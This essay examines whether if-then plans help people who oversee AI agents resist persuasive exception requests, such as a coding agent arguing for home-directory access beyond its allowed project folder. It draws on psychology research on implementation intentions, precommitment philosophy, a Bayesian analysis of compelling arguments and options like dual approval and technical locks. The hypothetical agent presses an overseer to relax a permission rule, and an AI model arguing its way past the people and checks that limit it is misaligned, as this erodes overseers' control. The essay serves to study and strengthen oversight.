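# If-then plans for people who oversee persuasive AI systems

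## What an if-then plan is and what an overseer must withstand

An if-then plan is a decision made in advance about what to do when a particular situation comes up. Psychologists call it an implementation intention. Since the 1990s they have tested it mostly on everyday goals, such as taking pills, exercising or finishing a term paper, and it often helps people do what they already meant to do. It might also be useful to people who oversee AI systems, who have rules to apply and face systems that can now argue fluently that a rule should not apply this time. A plan might help an overseer hold to the rule, but it might also make her hold to it when she ought to let it go. No published experiment seems to have tested either possibility on overseers facing a persuasive AI system, so any conclusion has to be inferred from related research, some of it quite distant.

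For example, an operator at a software company might approve permissions for a coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs code with little supervision. The company's rule lets her give the agent access only to the project folder, to keep it away from the rest of her home directory, where she has passwords, access keys and other clients' files. Halfway through a job, the agent asks for access to the whole home directory. It gives four reasons, all of which could be true: the build fails because a settings file is outside the project folder, it only needs to read files, the workaround would take most of a day, and whoever wrote the rule had less reliable agents in mind.

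Such a message is an exception request. If the operator agrees and this exposes the keys that the rule protects, she has wrongly granted an exception. But if the machine is a throwaway copy with nothing private on it, the rule's purpose would allow the access, so saying no is a false refusal. A method that makes one of these errors rarer can easily make the other more common.

### Two kinds of intention

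The psychologist Peter Gollwitzer drew the distinction on which this research rests. Gollwitzer (1999), in *Implementation Intentions*, defines a goal intention as a commitment to an outcome or a behaviour, in the form "I intend to reach x". An if-then plan serves such a goal and ties a situation to a response. For the operator the two might read:

- Goal intention: I intend to keep the agent inside the project folder.
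- If-then plan: If the agent asks for access to anything outside the project folder, then I will refuse and refer the request to the security team.

The situation in the if-part is the cue. *If-then planning* (Bieleke, Keller and Gollwitzer, 2021) allows for cues that are opportunities or obstacles, and an obstacle can come from inside or outside the person. So the operator could also write "If I catch myself thinking that this request is a special case, then I will refer it." A cue like "if the agent tries to manipulate me" looks less useful than a folder path. She can read a folder path off the screen, but to recognise manipulation she would have to make the judgement that a good manipulator interferes with.

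Good intentions are a weak guide to behaviour. By Gollwitzer's account, they explain only 20% to 30% of the variance in what people do. Deciding in advance when and where to act can help. Gollwitzer and Brandstatter (1997) asked students before Christmas to name projects for the holiday. Students who had already decided when and where to start finished about two thirds of their difficult projects, while the others finished about a quarter. Both groups finished around 80% of their easy projects. The students who planned may simply have been more organised, but in a follow-up the experimenters set the task, a report on Christmas Eve due within 48 hours, and asked half the students to choose a time and place to write it. Three quarters of those students wrote it in time, compared with a third of the rest.

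### How a plan is supposed to work

According to Gollwitzer, choosing a situation in advance, the "if" half of the plan, keeps it active in memory, so the person notices it sooner when it arrives. The "then" half links a response to that situation, so the person can start responding with little fresh thought.

The standard evidence that if-then plans help people notice the moment to act comes from an experiment with an errand. Aarts et al. (1999), in *To plan or not to plan?*, told participants to collect a coupon halfway along the hall between the laboratory and the cafeteria, which meant interrupting a walk that people make without thinking. Some participants made an if-then plan for the errand, while the others had only the goal. Parks-Stamm and Gollwitzer, in *Goal Implementation*, report that before the walk, participants had to decide as fast as they could whether strings of letters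 were real words. The planners were quicker on words describing the place where they had to act, and they were also better at collecting the coupon. Their quicker recognition statistically accounted for their advantage on the errand, a pattern that psychologists call mediation. This is suggestive but not conclusive, because nobody manipulated recognition speed on its own, and a more attentive participant might be both quicker with words and better at errands.

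The response half is called "strategic automaticity". It is strategic because the person sets it up on purpose, and automatic because, once the cue appears, the response starts quickly, takes up little mental capacity and needs no new decision. Gollwitzer (2014) writes in *Weakness of the will* that planners can act without deliberating on whether to act. The operator would therefore refuse before she began to weigh the agent's reasons. This automaticity makes the method attractive, but it is also the main danger, because the response can start in the wrong case.

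Brandstatter, Lengfelder and Gollwitzer (2001), in *Implementation Intentions and Efficient Action Initiation*, tested whether a planned response still works when the mind is busy. In one experiment, 68 students watched two small windows on a screen. Nonsense syllables appeared in the left window, and the students either said whatever came to mind (the easy task) or repeated the syllables aloud and memorised them (the hard task). In the right window, numbers and letters appeared, and the students had to press a button only for numbers. Half the students planned to respond especially fast to the number 5. The other half wrote the number 5 out twenty-five times, so that both groups were equally familiar with it and equally aware of what the experimenter hoped for. On average, the planners responded to the 5 34 milliseconds faster than to other numbers, while the comparison group responded 5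 milliseconds faster. The difficulty of the syllable task made no significant difference.

The usual measure of effect size in this literature is d, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individuals scatter around their group's average. The two averages here are 29 milliseconds apart and the standard deviations are 52 and 42, or about 47 when pooled, so d is roughly 0.6. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. With a d of 0.6 and bell-shaped scores, about 73% of the planners would do better than the average person in the comparison group. However, d does not measure whether the difference matters in practice, and 29 milliseconds is under 5% of the time these students took to press the button. Parks-Stamm and Gollwitzer cite a similar average d, 0.65, for plans compared with goal intentions alone, mostly on outcomes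 that matter more than a button press.

The experiment has two weaknesses. The planners' sentence was "I definitely want to respond to number 5 as quickly as possible", which only loosely counts as an if-then plan. And students found the hard syllable task only slightly harder than the easy one, rating them 5.3 and 4.7 on a ten-point scale. A further experiment with 33 students had a clearer difference in difficulty. They had to keep a moving circle inside a square with the mouse, and shrinking the square cut their accuracy from 97% to 82%. With the plan, they responded to the chosen number 83 milliseconds faster than to the others, compared with 62 milliseconds faster without it. The advantage with the plan was about the same in the hard phases as in the easy ones.

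Webb and Sheeran (2007), in *How do implementation intentions promote goal attainment?*, studied both halves of an if-then plan together. Participants prepared to find a made-up word, "avenda", in a word-search puzzle. Some only familiarised themselves with the word, while others planned to respond quickly when they saw it. Before the puzzle, the experimenters measured how readily the word came to mind and how strongly it called up the planned response. Planners did better at the puzzle, and each measure separately explained part of their advantage.

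I̶t̶ ̶i̶s̶

 a long way from these tasks to the operator's screen. Nobody argued with the students that the number 5 deserved no special treatment, and they had milliseconds to react where she has as long as she likes. One finding in Gollwitzer's 2014 article bears more closely on her case. When researchers added a reason to the plan, making it an "if-then-why" plan, it worked less well, apparently because thinking about reasons brings deliberate control back in. An exception request is a message full of reasons. If people's own reasons can weaken a plan, an agent's reasons might too, though nobody has tested that.

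### Who the overseers are, and what the law asks

The operator approves permissions one at a time. Other overseers watch dashboards or logs and can halt a system that misbehaves. Still others review the system's output, such as a code change or a loan recommendation, before it takes effect. All of them can say no, and may read text from the system that bears on that decision.

The European Commission's *Article 14* entry gives the current wording of the EU AI Act's provision on human oversight. The provision covers only systems that the Act classes as high-risk. An ordinary coding agent probably isn't one, so the operator's rule comes from her employer. Providers, the companies that put a high-risk system on the market, must supply it so that overseers can understand its capacities and limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. For remote biometric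 identification, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

Overseers must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue in *Automation bias in the AI Act* that this focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. Article 14 also has no provision about systems that argue. The Act describes automation bias as relying on output automatically, but an operator who reads the agent's message carefully, checks what she can and finds the case convincing has not done that, and she may still be about to hand over the keys.

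None of this is binding yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, set start dates of 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in products under the safety laws listed in Annex I. Systems on the market before those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

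### Forgetting, temptation and argument

An overseer can fail to apply a rule in quite different ways, and a defence against one may do little against another.

By the fortieth request of the afternoon, the operator may forget the folder rule and click "approve". If-then plans have some of their clearest successes against forgetting. In a study of breast self-examination that Parks-Stamm and Gollwitzer describe, 64% of the women who planned when and where to examine themselves did so, against 14% of the others. Of the women without a plan who didn't do it, 70% blamed forgetting. Brandstatter and colleagues asked 41 patients at a hospital for opiate withdrawal to write a curriculum vitae by five o'clock. Twelve of the 20 who planned when and where to write it handed one in. None of the 21 who planned their lunch instead did, although they said they were just as committed. For the operator,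 a warning that appears whenever a request reaches outside the folder might work as well as a plan.

She may remember the rule and be tempted to skip it, even though she does not think that would be right. Refusing means a stalled build, a form to fill in and a late evening, and she could avoid all that with one click. A plan could help because she would have decided how to respond before the temptation arrives, but a quicker referral process could also help by making refusal less unpleasant.

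The agent may also argue her out of following the rule. She remembers it and doesn't want to cut corners, but after reading the message she believes that applying it here would be a mistake. Neither a reminder nor more willpower would help, because she hasn't forgotten the rule and no longer sees anything to resist. Gollwitzer's 2014 article lists four main challenges in pursuing a goal: getting started, staying on track, giving up when an effort is failing, and saving energy for later. The list does not include being persuaded that the goal doesn't apply today. If the agent happens to be right, her case looks most like the third challenge, where the right response is to give up.

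An agent may also weaken a plan by arguing against the goal it serves. Plans help people who hold the underlying goal strongly and do little for those who hold it weakly, so persuading the operator that the folder rule is pointless today would undermine her plan. It is hard to say how quickly the plan would then stop working. Gollwitzer's 1999 article describes an experiment in which participants learned, after planning, that they no longer had to reach the goal. The plan still had an effect at first, but the effect was gone 48 hours later. The experiment tested memory for the planned options, not resistance to an argument. If refusals behave the same way, though, the operator's plan might keep working long enough after she changes her mind to determine her answer to a request she handles within minutes.

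## Theory: when it is reasonable to refuse a convincing argument

A plan that keeps the operator refusing after she has changed her mind helps her only if her earlier judgement was better. Philosophers and economists have argued for decades about when an earlier decision should overrule a later one, mostly using examples like cigarettes, alcohol and dessert. Their arguments apply only partly to overseers, because someone who has just read a good argument may know more than she did before, which is usually not true of someone who craves a cigarette.

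### Ulysses and his crew

In the *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. The goddess Circe tells him to stop his crew's ears with wax and have them tie him to the mast. She adds what amounts to an if-then plan: if he begs them to free him, they must tie him tighter. In *Ulysses Unbound*, Pelc (2026) asks how the crew know whether to trust the Ulysses who asked to be tied up or the one who begs to be freed. They can manage without an answer because only Ulysses hears the song and only they can steer. An AI agent's operator lacks this separation, since she both reads the agent's message and controls the "approve" button.

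The philosopher Jon Elster, author of *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), defines self-binding strictly. As Verbeek (2007) reports it, a person commits herself when she acts now to leave herself fewer options later than she would otherwise have had. Elster also doubts that anyone can choose against her preferences of the moment, so in his view Ulysses needs the rope. By Elster's definition, an if-then plan does not bind the operator, who can still click "approve". It counts as precommitment only in a looser sense that covers any step a person takes now to influence a later choice.

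The economist Thomas Schelling asked whose side a bystander should take when a person's earlier and later selves disagree. Schelling (1982), in *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command*, begins with a film of *Moby Dick* in which three sailors hold down Captain Ahab, who has just lost a leg, so that the blacksmith can cauterise the stump. Ahab understands the medical stakes but begs not to be burnt. The sailors ignore him, and afterwards he bears them no grudge. Schelling thinks they were plainly right, but he doesn't conclude that the earlier self should always win. Schelling (1980), in *The intimate contest for self-command*, recalls that as a boy he dreamed of Antarctica and toughened himself by going to bed with one blanket too few. He was warm when he made that decision each evening and cold when he woke up. Whoever wrote the folder rule may be in the same position as the boy at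 bedtime, since they don't have to sit through the stalled build.

In the same essay, Schelling writes that he found a limit of zero easier to enforce than a flexible ration. He once allowed himself tobacco only after the evening meal, which led to "tortured reasoning" on Thanksgiving afternoons and to many token sandwiches eaten so that they would count as the meal. "Nothing outside the project folder" is a limit of zero. Adding "unless the job needs it" would invite an argument about every job.

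Even a clear rule leaves room for argument about what it covers. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, describes how a negotiator can release an opponent from a commitment by persuading him that he has misread it or that its terms are ambiguous. The agent could argue that the settings file is part of the project, without challenging the folder rule itself.

### Refusing to reconsider

Richard Holton's *How Is Strength of Will Possible?* gives the most developed defence of holding firm. Holton defines a resolution as an intention a person forms partly to defeat inclinations she expects to have later. He distinguishes revising a resolution, which means changing it, from reconsidering it, which means suspending it and reopening the question. Once she reopens the question, her earlier resolution is only one consideration among many, and it may well be rational to drop it. But she can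 have a good reason not to reopen the question. Holton compares suspending a resolution to taking the bolts out of a sluice gate just to feel the force of the water. She may still remind herself of the resolution and her reasons for it, which is like inspecting the bolts.

Holton's *Strength of Will* (2009) gives an example that involves no temptation. A ship's instruments show an attack coming from somewhere within a 30-degree arc. The captain could work out the exact position and fire one missile, but more attacks are on the way, so she decides to fire a barrage across the whole arc when the moment comes. If she reconsidered then, she would find a better option, but it is reasonable for her not to, because using more missiles saves her attention. An operator with forty requests to review might accept some false refusals for the same reason.

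Holton thinks that the refusal to reconsider has to come from habit, because someone who is deciding whether to reconsider has already begun reconsidering. If-then plans seem suited to this because they make the response automatic, and a footnote in his paper cites Gollwitzer's evidence that resolutions work far better with such a plan.

Holton's theory fits less well when the pressure comes from argument. In another footnote, Holton allows that a person who becomes convinced, even unreasonably, that her resolution rested on a false premise can drop it without weakness of will. The exception is when the conviction is a rationalisation produced by her own desires. One of the agent's four reasons was that the author of the rule had less reliable agents in mind, which disputes a premise. If the operator gives in to that reason, she may be making a mistake, but it isn't weakness of will as Holton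 defines it.

*Reconsidering Resolutions* (2016) raises the further difficulty that the intention not to reconsider is as open to temptation as the intention it protects. *Rational Resoluteness and Intrapersonal Disagreement* (2021) offers a different reason to hold firm, which is that a person should take seriously the disagreement between her past and present judgements. This reason suits the operator better because it applies to beliefs as well as cravings. It helps her less if the agent has told her something true that she didn't know when she made the plan.

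### The charge of rule-worship

Suppose the agent is working on a throwaway machine with no passwords or keys on it, and tells the operator so. Refusing then protects nothing and delays the work by most of a day. An operator who refuses anyway has put the rule above its purpose, a mistake that philosophers call rule-worship. She can't reply that the rule is usually right, because she has just read a reason to think this case is unusual. Nor can she appeal to having made up her mind yesterday, since Holton himself accepts that people cannot create a reason to do something merely by intending to do it. Bales and Handfield (2021) illustrate the puzzle with the Cookie Monster, who looks irrational if he holds out, given what he now believes and wants, and irrational if he gives in, given his resolution.

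The operator's refusal to weigh evidence also looks like wilful ignorance, because considering evidence cannot, on average, worsen a careful reasoner's decisions if it takes no time or effort. If she will refuse whatever the message contains, a filter on folder paths could do her job. Employers presumably want a person to handle cases that the rule's author didn't foresee.

I think the best reply concedes that she should weigh the argument, and then asks how much it weighs.

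### What a convincing argument is worth

Bayes' rule is the formula for updating a probability on new evidence. Call a request legitimate if the rule's own purpose would allow it, and call an argument compelling if the operator can find nothing wrong with it from the message alone. Suppose that 10% of exception requests are legitimate, and that a legitimate one comes with a compelling argument 90% of the time. What she should conclude depends on how often an illegitimate request comes with one too. If that happens 5% of the time, then

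P(legitimate | compelling) = (0.10 × 0.90) / (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.05) = 0.67.

A skilled persuader might manage it 65% of the time. These figures are only illustrative, and experiments with persuasive AI systems give a better idea of real success rates. Per 1,000 requests, they work out as follows:

| | Ordinary arguer | Skilled persuader |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimate requests with a compelling argument | 90 | 90 |
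| Illegitimate requests with a compelling argument | 45 | 585 |
| Chance that a compelling request is legitimate | 67% | 13% |

The operator could receive the same message from the ordinary arguer or the skilled persuader. A compelling argument from the ordinary arguer is 18 times as likely to come with a legitimate request as with an illegitimate one. The ratio is only 1.4 for the skilled persuader, so the argument barely raises her initial 10% estimate that the request is legitimate. If she can't tell which she is facing and thinks the two equally likely, the chance that the request is legitimate is 22%. A system that argues fluently for every request would have the same effect as the skilled persuader, even if it isn't malicious.

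She also has to consider how much harm each error does. Let G be the gain from granting a legitimate request, compared with refusing it, and L the loss from granting an illegitimate one. If p is the chance that a request is legitimate, granting it is worthwhile on average only if pG > (1 − p)L, which means that p must exceed L / (L + G). If L is ten times G, the threshold is 10/11, or 91%. Even the ordinary arguer's compelling requests fall well short of that. Granting all 135 of them would bring 90 units of gain and 450 of loss. If 10% of all requests are legitimate, a compelling argument raises p to the threshold only when no more than 1% of illegitimate requests come with one.

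So an operator who refuses a convincing request may be giving the argument the weight it deserves, rather than following a rule blindly. She should decide how much weight that is beforehand, because the decision depends on her estimate of how easily a bad request could come with such a good argument. If she waits until the argument has convinced her, she may think "Nobody could make this up", which is what a successful persuader would want her to think. If she makes the estimate in advance, the message can't influence it.

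### Where the case for refusal fails

The calculation ignores what the argument says, which makes sense only while the operator has nothing else to go on. Often she can check the facts herself. Suppose she can check whether the machine holds any private files, and her check clears 95% of legitimate requests and 1% of illegitimate ones. Even after the skilled persuader's message, passing the check raises the chance that the request is legitimate from 13% to 94%, which is enough to grant it. If the check cleared 2% of illegitimate requests, the chance would be 88% and she should still refuse. The check also has to be independent of the agent, so she can't rely on a list of files that the agent produced. When a good check takes little effort, a plan that prescribes checking should work better than one that prescribes refusal.

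Refusing may also be the worse error. An agent that monitors equipment on a hospital ward might ask to page the on-call doctor outside permitted hours. Wrongly granting the request would wake the doctor, but wrongly refusing it could lead to a patient's death. If the gain from a right grant is ten times the loss from a wrong one, the threshold falls to 9%, and the operator should grant the request before reading any argument. An agent can claim that refusal would be disastrous, so the operator shouldn't take the values of the gain and loss from its message either. Whoever writes the rule should set them. If requests can be referred quickly, refusing only causes a delay, which makes G smaller and the threshold higher.

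The rule itself may also be bad. If 90% of exception requests are legitimate, a request backed by a compelling argument from the skilled persuader has a 93% chance of being legitimate, and the operator should grant it. If she refuses every request, she will have trouble discovering that the rule is bad, because she never learns how the refused requests would have turned out. Somebody has to review a sample of refusals later, away from the agent's arguments, and change the rule if most of those refusals were wrong. Holton also accepts that some resolutions should be abandoned. He says that a person who resolves to go without water for two days, just to see what it feels like, is merely stubborn if she persists after becoming desperately thirsty.

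### What holds a precommitment in place

Precommitments can be ranked by what a persuader must overcome to undo them. A private plan is the weakest, because the operator can drop it as soon as she changes her mind. The agent also can't see it, so it doesn't discourage requests. But it takes almost no effort to make, and she can easily abandon it when it is wrong.

She would also be embarrassed to break a public promise, such as telling her colleagues that she never approves access outside the folder herself. Schelling points out in his bargaining essay that a pledge of reputation works only if other people can see both the promise and the outcome, so her colleagues would have to read the approval log. AI companies' "if-then commitments" are also public promises, but they bind organisations. Anthropic (2026), for example, describes its earlier policy of requiring stricter safeguards for any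 model that passed certain capability levels. In February 2026 the company dropped its unilateral pledge to pause development if its models' capabilities far outstripped safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes a board member who described what the company was giving up as "tying [ourselves] to the mast".

Requiring a second person's consent is stronger, since the operator can no longer grant the request alone. Schelling also saw the weakness of this approach, which is that the other side can find the third party and negotiate with him instead. The second person adds little if he only reads the agent's message, and is much more useful if he looks at the machine. Suppose both people only read the message, judge it independently, and have the same chance of finding the argument compelling. The skilled persuader then convinces both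 of them on 380 of the 900 illegitimate requests, down from 585 with one reader, but a request that convinces both still has only an 18% chance of being legitimate.

A technical lock is the strongest option. The permission system could make it impossible to open anything outside the folder during a job, much as a time lock keeps bank staff out of their own vault. An argument could then work only on someone able to reconfigure the system. But the lock also stops every legitimate exception, which makes it a poor choice for the hospital ward. Schelling describes a milder arrangement among people trying to quit smoking, who allow themselves a cigarette at any time if they have given a few hours' notice. They seldom give notice, and almost always withdraw it before the time is up. A permission system could similarly delay access to the home directory long enough for the security team to reply.

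## Meta-analyses of if-then plans

A private plan is the weakest of these precommitments, but psychologists have tested it hundreds of times, so we can say how much it usually helps. A meta-analysis pools many studies into one average effect, generally giving larger studies more weight. *Implementation Intentions and Goal Achievement* (Gollwitzer and Sheeran, 2006) combined 94 independent tests, which had over 8,000 participants according to Gollwitzer and Oettingen (2011). It is the source of the average d of 0.65 that Parks-Stamm and Gollwitzer cite. Plans helped people to get started, to give up on failing efforts and to shield what they were doing from unwanted influences, which is the help the operator needs most.

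Later estimates are lower. The most cautious one so far is 0.15, less than a quarter of the 2006 figure.

### How the average fell

Keller, Gollwitzer and Sheeran (2020), in *Changing behavior using the model of action phases*, averaged the existing meta-analyses and found a d of 0.54 (95% interval 0.51 to 0.57), as Breitwieser and Reinelt (2026) report in *The effectiveness of implementation intentions in children*. The interval overstates the precision of the estimate, because the separate meta-analyses ranged from 0.24 to 0.99 and averaging them doesn't remove a bias they share.

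*The when and how of planning* (Sheeran, Listrom and Gollwitzer, 2025) analysed 642 individual tests of if-then plans. The average effect ranged from 0.27 to 0.66, depending on whether researchers had measured what people did, felt or thought. Yu-kai Chou's guide to if-then planning (2026), which summarises the paper for product designers, gives 0.27 for the 301 tests of behaviour and 0.36 for all 642 tests. The Behavioral Scientist's glossary entry on implementation intentions gives the same two figures, with a 95% interval of 0.33 to 0.40 for the overall one. Whether the operator clicks "approve" is a matter of behaviour, so 0.27 is the better starting point for estimating the effect on her.

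It isn't clear why the average fell so far, but some of the change may come from what researchers chose to study. According to Chou, the 2006 meta-analysis put the effect on health behaviours at about 0.59, while later reviews of physical activity found 0.15 to 0.3. Breitwieser and Reinelt noticed that recent studies of children also tend to report smaller effects. They suggest this is partly because the studies of children with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), who seem to benefit most from plans, all date from 2004 to 2011.

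### Correcting for publication bias

Publication bias could have inflated all these averages, because studies that find an effect are more likely to be published. Small studies make the problem worse. The median sample in Breitwieser and Reinelt's review had about 48 children. With 24 in each group, a difference is statistically significant only if d is at least about 0.58. If the true effect were 0.15 and journals published only significant results, every published study of that size would report an effect at least about 3.9 times the true size.

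Chou reports that published and unpublished studies in the 2006 meta-analysis had almost the same average effect, 0.65 and 0.67. This is reassuring about publication bias only if the unpublished studies in the meta-analysis resembled those that couldn't be found.

Sheeran and colleagues used two stricter methods. The older one, trim-and-fill, uses a plot of each study's effect against its precision. Large studies should cluster near the true average and small ones should scatter widely on both sides, forming a symmetrical funnel. If small studies with weak or negative results are missing, the funnel is lopsided. Trim-and-fill estimates how many are missing, adds mirror images of the studies on the crowded side and recalculates the average. This lowered the average only slightly, from 0.36 to 0.35. But the method relies only on the funnel's shape, so it can miss bias that leaves the funnel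 fairly symmetrical.

The newer method, robust Bayesian meta-analysis, doesn't require researchers to know how the bias worked. *Meta-analyses in psychology often overestimate evidence for and size of effects* describes choosing a correction as a "Catch-22" because researchers need to know the conditions behind a set of studies to choose the right one, but can't know those conditions without first correcting for the bias. The Bayesian method therefore fits many models. Some assume that significant results are more likely to be published, and others that smaller studies report larger effects. Some assume that plans have an average effect of exactly zero. The method then averages the models' estimates, giving more weight to models that fit the data better. For the 642 tests, the averaged estimate was 0.15, with a 95% interval of 0.08 to 0.22.

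Critics say that the method over-corrects. Replication Index's *Closer to Zero Does Not Mean Closer to the Truth* describes two ways in which the method's default settings lower estimates. First, the models that allow for an effect assume that it is probably close to zero. Second, the models that fix the effect at exactly zero start with half the total weight, and any weight they keep lowers the average further. In the post's example, the first shrinks a true effect of 0.20 to 0.10, and the second shrinks it to 0.05 if the two kinds of model end up with equal weight.

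Neither the starting assumption nor the zero-effect models can have had a strong pull here. Replication Index accepts that the starting assumption matters little when the data are informative, and data from 642 tests should be. The zero-effect models can't have kept much weight, because Chou reports that the same analysis found extreme evidence that the effect is real. The models may also be wrong about the bias, which is more worrying. A correction that treats large effects in small studies as exaggeration will also shrink the estimates from small studies whose large effects are real, perhaps because the experimenters supervised the planning closely. *A meta-analyst should make informed decisions*, a preprint on the Bayesian method, notes that no correction for publication bias clearly outperforms the others.

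It is easier to compare the estimates as success rates. Suppose that half of the people without a plan reach some goal, and that success depends on an underlying score with a bell-shaped distribution. The share of planners who reach it would then be:

| Estimate | d | Planners who reach the goal |
|---|---|---|
| 94 tests, 2006 | 0.65 | 74% |
| Average of earlier meta-analyses, 2020 | 0.54 | 71% |
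| 642 tests, all outcomes, 2025 | 0.36 | 64% |
| The same 642 tests after trim-and-fill | 0.35 | 64% |
| The same 642 tests after Bayesian correction | 0.15 | 56% |
| 301 tests of behaviour, uncorrected | 0.27 | 61% |

The corrected figures cover all outcomes, as noted in the Behavioral Scientist entry, so the table has no corrected figure for behaviour. If the Bayesian correction reduced the behaviour estimate by the same proportion as the overall estimate, the result would be about 0.11. That is only a guess, since the bias might be weaker or stronger in tests of behaviour.

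In Breitwieser and Reinelt's review of studies with children, the estimated effect depends heavily on the method used to correct for publication bias. The review is a registered report, meaning the journal reviewed the study plan before the results were in. It covers 52 effects from 42 studies with 12,957 participants, and the average age in every study was under 13. The uncorrected average was 0.31 (95% interval 0.21 to 0.41), measured in Hedges' g, which is d with a small adjustment for small samples. PET-PEESE, which extends the trend from small to large studies to an imaginary study so large that chance plays no part, gave 0.15. A selection model, which estimates how much less likely non-significant results are to get into the literature, gave 0.38, higher than the uncorrected figure. There was no clear sign of selection in that model.

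Leaving out studies also changed the average. It fell to 0.18 without the outliers, one of which had an effect of 2.85. Without the studies at high risk of bias, it rose to 0.47 or 0.52, depending on how the authors judged the risk. They take the rise to mean that effects are larger in better studies. But only two of the 52 effects had a low risk of bias on one way of judging, and none did on the other.

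About two thirds of the variation between the children's results was beyond what chance would produce, so the average effect of 0.31 could include some groups whom plans help a lot and others whom they don't help at all. The average for children with ADHD, or at higher risk of it, was 0.55. Several laboratory studies found no significant benefit for other children, possibly because the tasks were too easy to require a plan. The operator presumably has ordinary self-control, so results from clinical groups may overstate how much plans would help her.

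### What makes a plan stronger

The wording of a plan seems to matter. "I will refer requests for access outside the folder" and "If the agent asks for access outside the folder, then I will refer the request" commit the operator to the same thing. But in the 642 tests, plans in a true if-then format had an average effect of 0.43, compared with 0.29 for the rest, according to Chou. Plans that people rehearsed averaged 0.45, compared with 0.33 for plans they never rehearsed. Sheeran and colleagues also found larger effects when people were highly motivated to reach the goal.

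Most of these comparisons are presumably between different studies, so other differences between the studies may explain the results. Experimenters who ask for rehearsal may also run tighter experiments or measure results sooner. The figures are also not corrected for publication bias. But rewording a plan and repeating it takes only a minute or two, so the operator loses little if the advice is wrong. Most of the studies of children also used rehearsal, usually by having the children repeat the plan three times.

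Sheeran and colleagues also sorted plans by what went into the two halves. A cue could be a time and place, or a "task juncture", such as the moment when the operator closes one request and opens the next. Responses included ignoring something and "inner speech", which means saying something to oneself. For the operator, these might be:

- If the agent tells me that this case is special, then I will ignore that and check the folder path.
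- If the agent tells me that this case is special, then I will tell myself "exceptions go to the security team".

Many kinds of cue and response could work, including cues that are thoughts, according to a Silicon Canals article. Research on children offers little support for this. Only one study with children used an internal cue, so Breitwieser and Reinelt couldn't test their expectation that external cues work better.

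A plan should also name something to do. Gollwitzer (2015), in *Setting one's mind on action*, reports that plans not to do something are less effective than plans to do something else or to ignore the temptation. "Then I will refer it to the security team" is therefore a better response than "then I will not approve it". Ignoring the temptation is riskier with an exception request than with a dessert, because the operator may ignore the fact that justifies the exception.

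### Whether employers can supply the plan

Companies are likely to hand overseers a script instead of asking each of them to write one. The evidence suggests that plans can also work for people who didn't write them. Chou reports that the meta-analysis of 642 tests found no advantage for plans whose cues participants had chosen themselves. He also describes a 2009 trial by Armitage on reducing alcohol consumption, in which people drank less with either kind of plan, with no significant difference between the two.

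In the research on children, supplied plans did somewhat better than plans the children wrote themselves, though again the difference wasn't significant. Experimenters provided the plan, or examples to choose from, in 38 cases, and the children wrote their own in 14. Two studies that graded the children's own plans found that only the good ones worked. In one analysis, forms that guided children through the parts of a plan did better than the bare if-then sentence, but only four studies used them. A company could try a similar form, with the response already printed and space for overseers to fill in the cues they meet at work.

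If-then plans given to people are harder to rely on when the goal is also given to them. Breitwieser and Reinelt point out that adults usually join these studies with their own goals, while children often have goals that adults chose for them. Just over half of the studies of children measured motivation, and hardly any tested whether it changed the plan's effect. The operator is in a similar position to the children, since her employer wrote the folder rule and she may not care about it.

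*How to maximize implementation intention effects* describes an advantage of plans depending on commitment: people are less likely to keep carrying out plans for obsolete goals. If the folder rule stopped making sense, a weaker plan would lead to fewer false refusals. The chapter lists low self-efficacy, meaning little faith in one's ability to reach a goal, as another limit on plans. An operator who assumes that the agent understands the system better than she does might have low self-efficacy, even if she cares about the rule.

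### Eating, drinking and smoking

Reviews of plans to break bad habits are closer to the operator's situation than reviews of plans to exercise or attend screening appointments, because the person has to turn down something attractive. *Do implementation intentions help to eat a healthy diet?*, a 2011 review of 23 studies, reported an average effect of 0.51 for plans to eat more healthy food and 0.29 for plans to eat less unhealthy food. Someone who plans to eat an apple after lunch mostly has to remember it, while someone who plans to refuse cake has to do so while looking at it, which is more like refusing an agent that offers a quick end to a stalled build. If publication bias also inflated the 0.29 figure, the real effect is smaller.

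Breitwieser and Reinelt note that reviews of smoking and of substance use also found that plans help on average. But a study of smoking can easily fail to test a plan. In one study aimed at keeping adolescents from starting to smoke, only three of the 53 in the comparison group started, so even a perfect plan could have made little difference. Studies of overseers could have the same problem. If nearly all overseers would refuse bad requests anyway, a trial would need a great many requests to show whether a plan helps.

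### Who took part, and what they were up against

Most people in these studies wanted the outcome. The Behavioral Scientist entry describes a study of cervical screening in which 114 women at an English medical practice returned a questionnaire, and some of them also wrote down when, where and how they would make an appointment. Of those who planned, 92% attended, compared with 69% of the others. Both groups were already highly motivated. Half of the women who received the questionnaire never returned it, so we don't know from this result how a plan would have affected them.

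A much larger trial, before Pennsylvania's 2008 presidential primary, covered 287,228 registered Democrats. Callers asked some of them whether they intended to vote and then led them through a plan for getting to the polls. Turnout was 43.8% among those on the call list, compared with 42.9% among people who received no call. Many of those on the list never answered, and the estimated effect on the people callers reached was 4.1 percentage points. Voting and screening differ too much for a fair comparison, but an employer who gives a plan to every overseer should probably expect a result closer to the voting one, because some overseers won't read the plan and others won't care about the rule.

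Most studies of children also measured results soon after the planning, 35 of them for the first time within 24 hours. Effects were not significantly smaller in studies that waited longer, but the studies with the longest follow-ups usually repeated the planning sessions during that time. The operator, however, might make her plan during training in January and first need it in June.

The obstacles in these studies, such as a tempting cake, seldom change in response to the person. One of the children's studies dealt with persuasion directly by having children plan how to cope with advertising. Each child planned one of four coping strategies, but the researchers scored all four together, so the result can't show whether children used the one they had planned. An advertisement also stays the same when a child resists it, whereas an agent that meets a refusal can try a different reason. It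 can also ask the operator to copy the settings file into the project folder herself. Her plan's cue is about access outside the folder, so the plan doesn't clearly cover this request.

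## Experiments on temptation and distraction

Psychologists usually study how people shield a goal from temptation and distraction by giving them a dull task and putting something more attractive nearby. The operator is in a similar position when she is trying to apply the folder rule on a slow afternoon and the agent keeps offering her a quicker way to finish.

### The clown and the commercials

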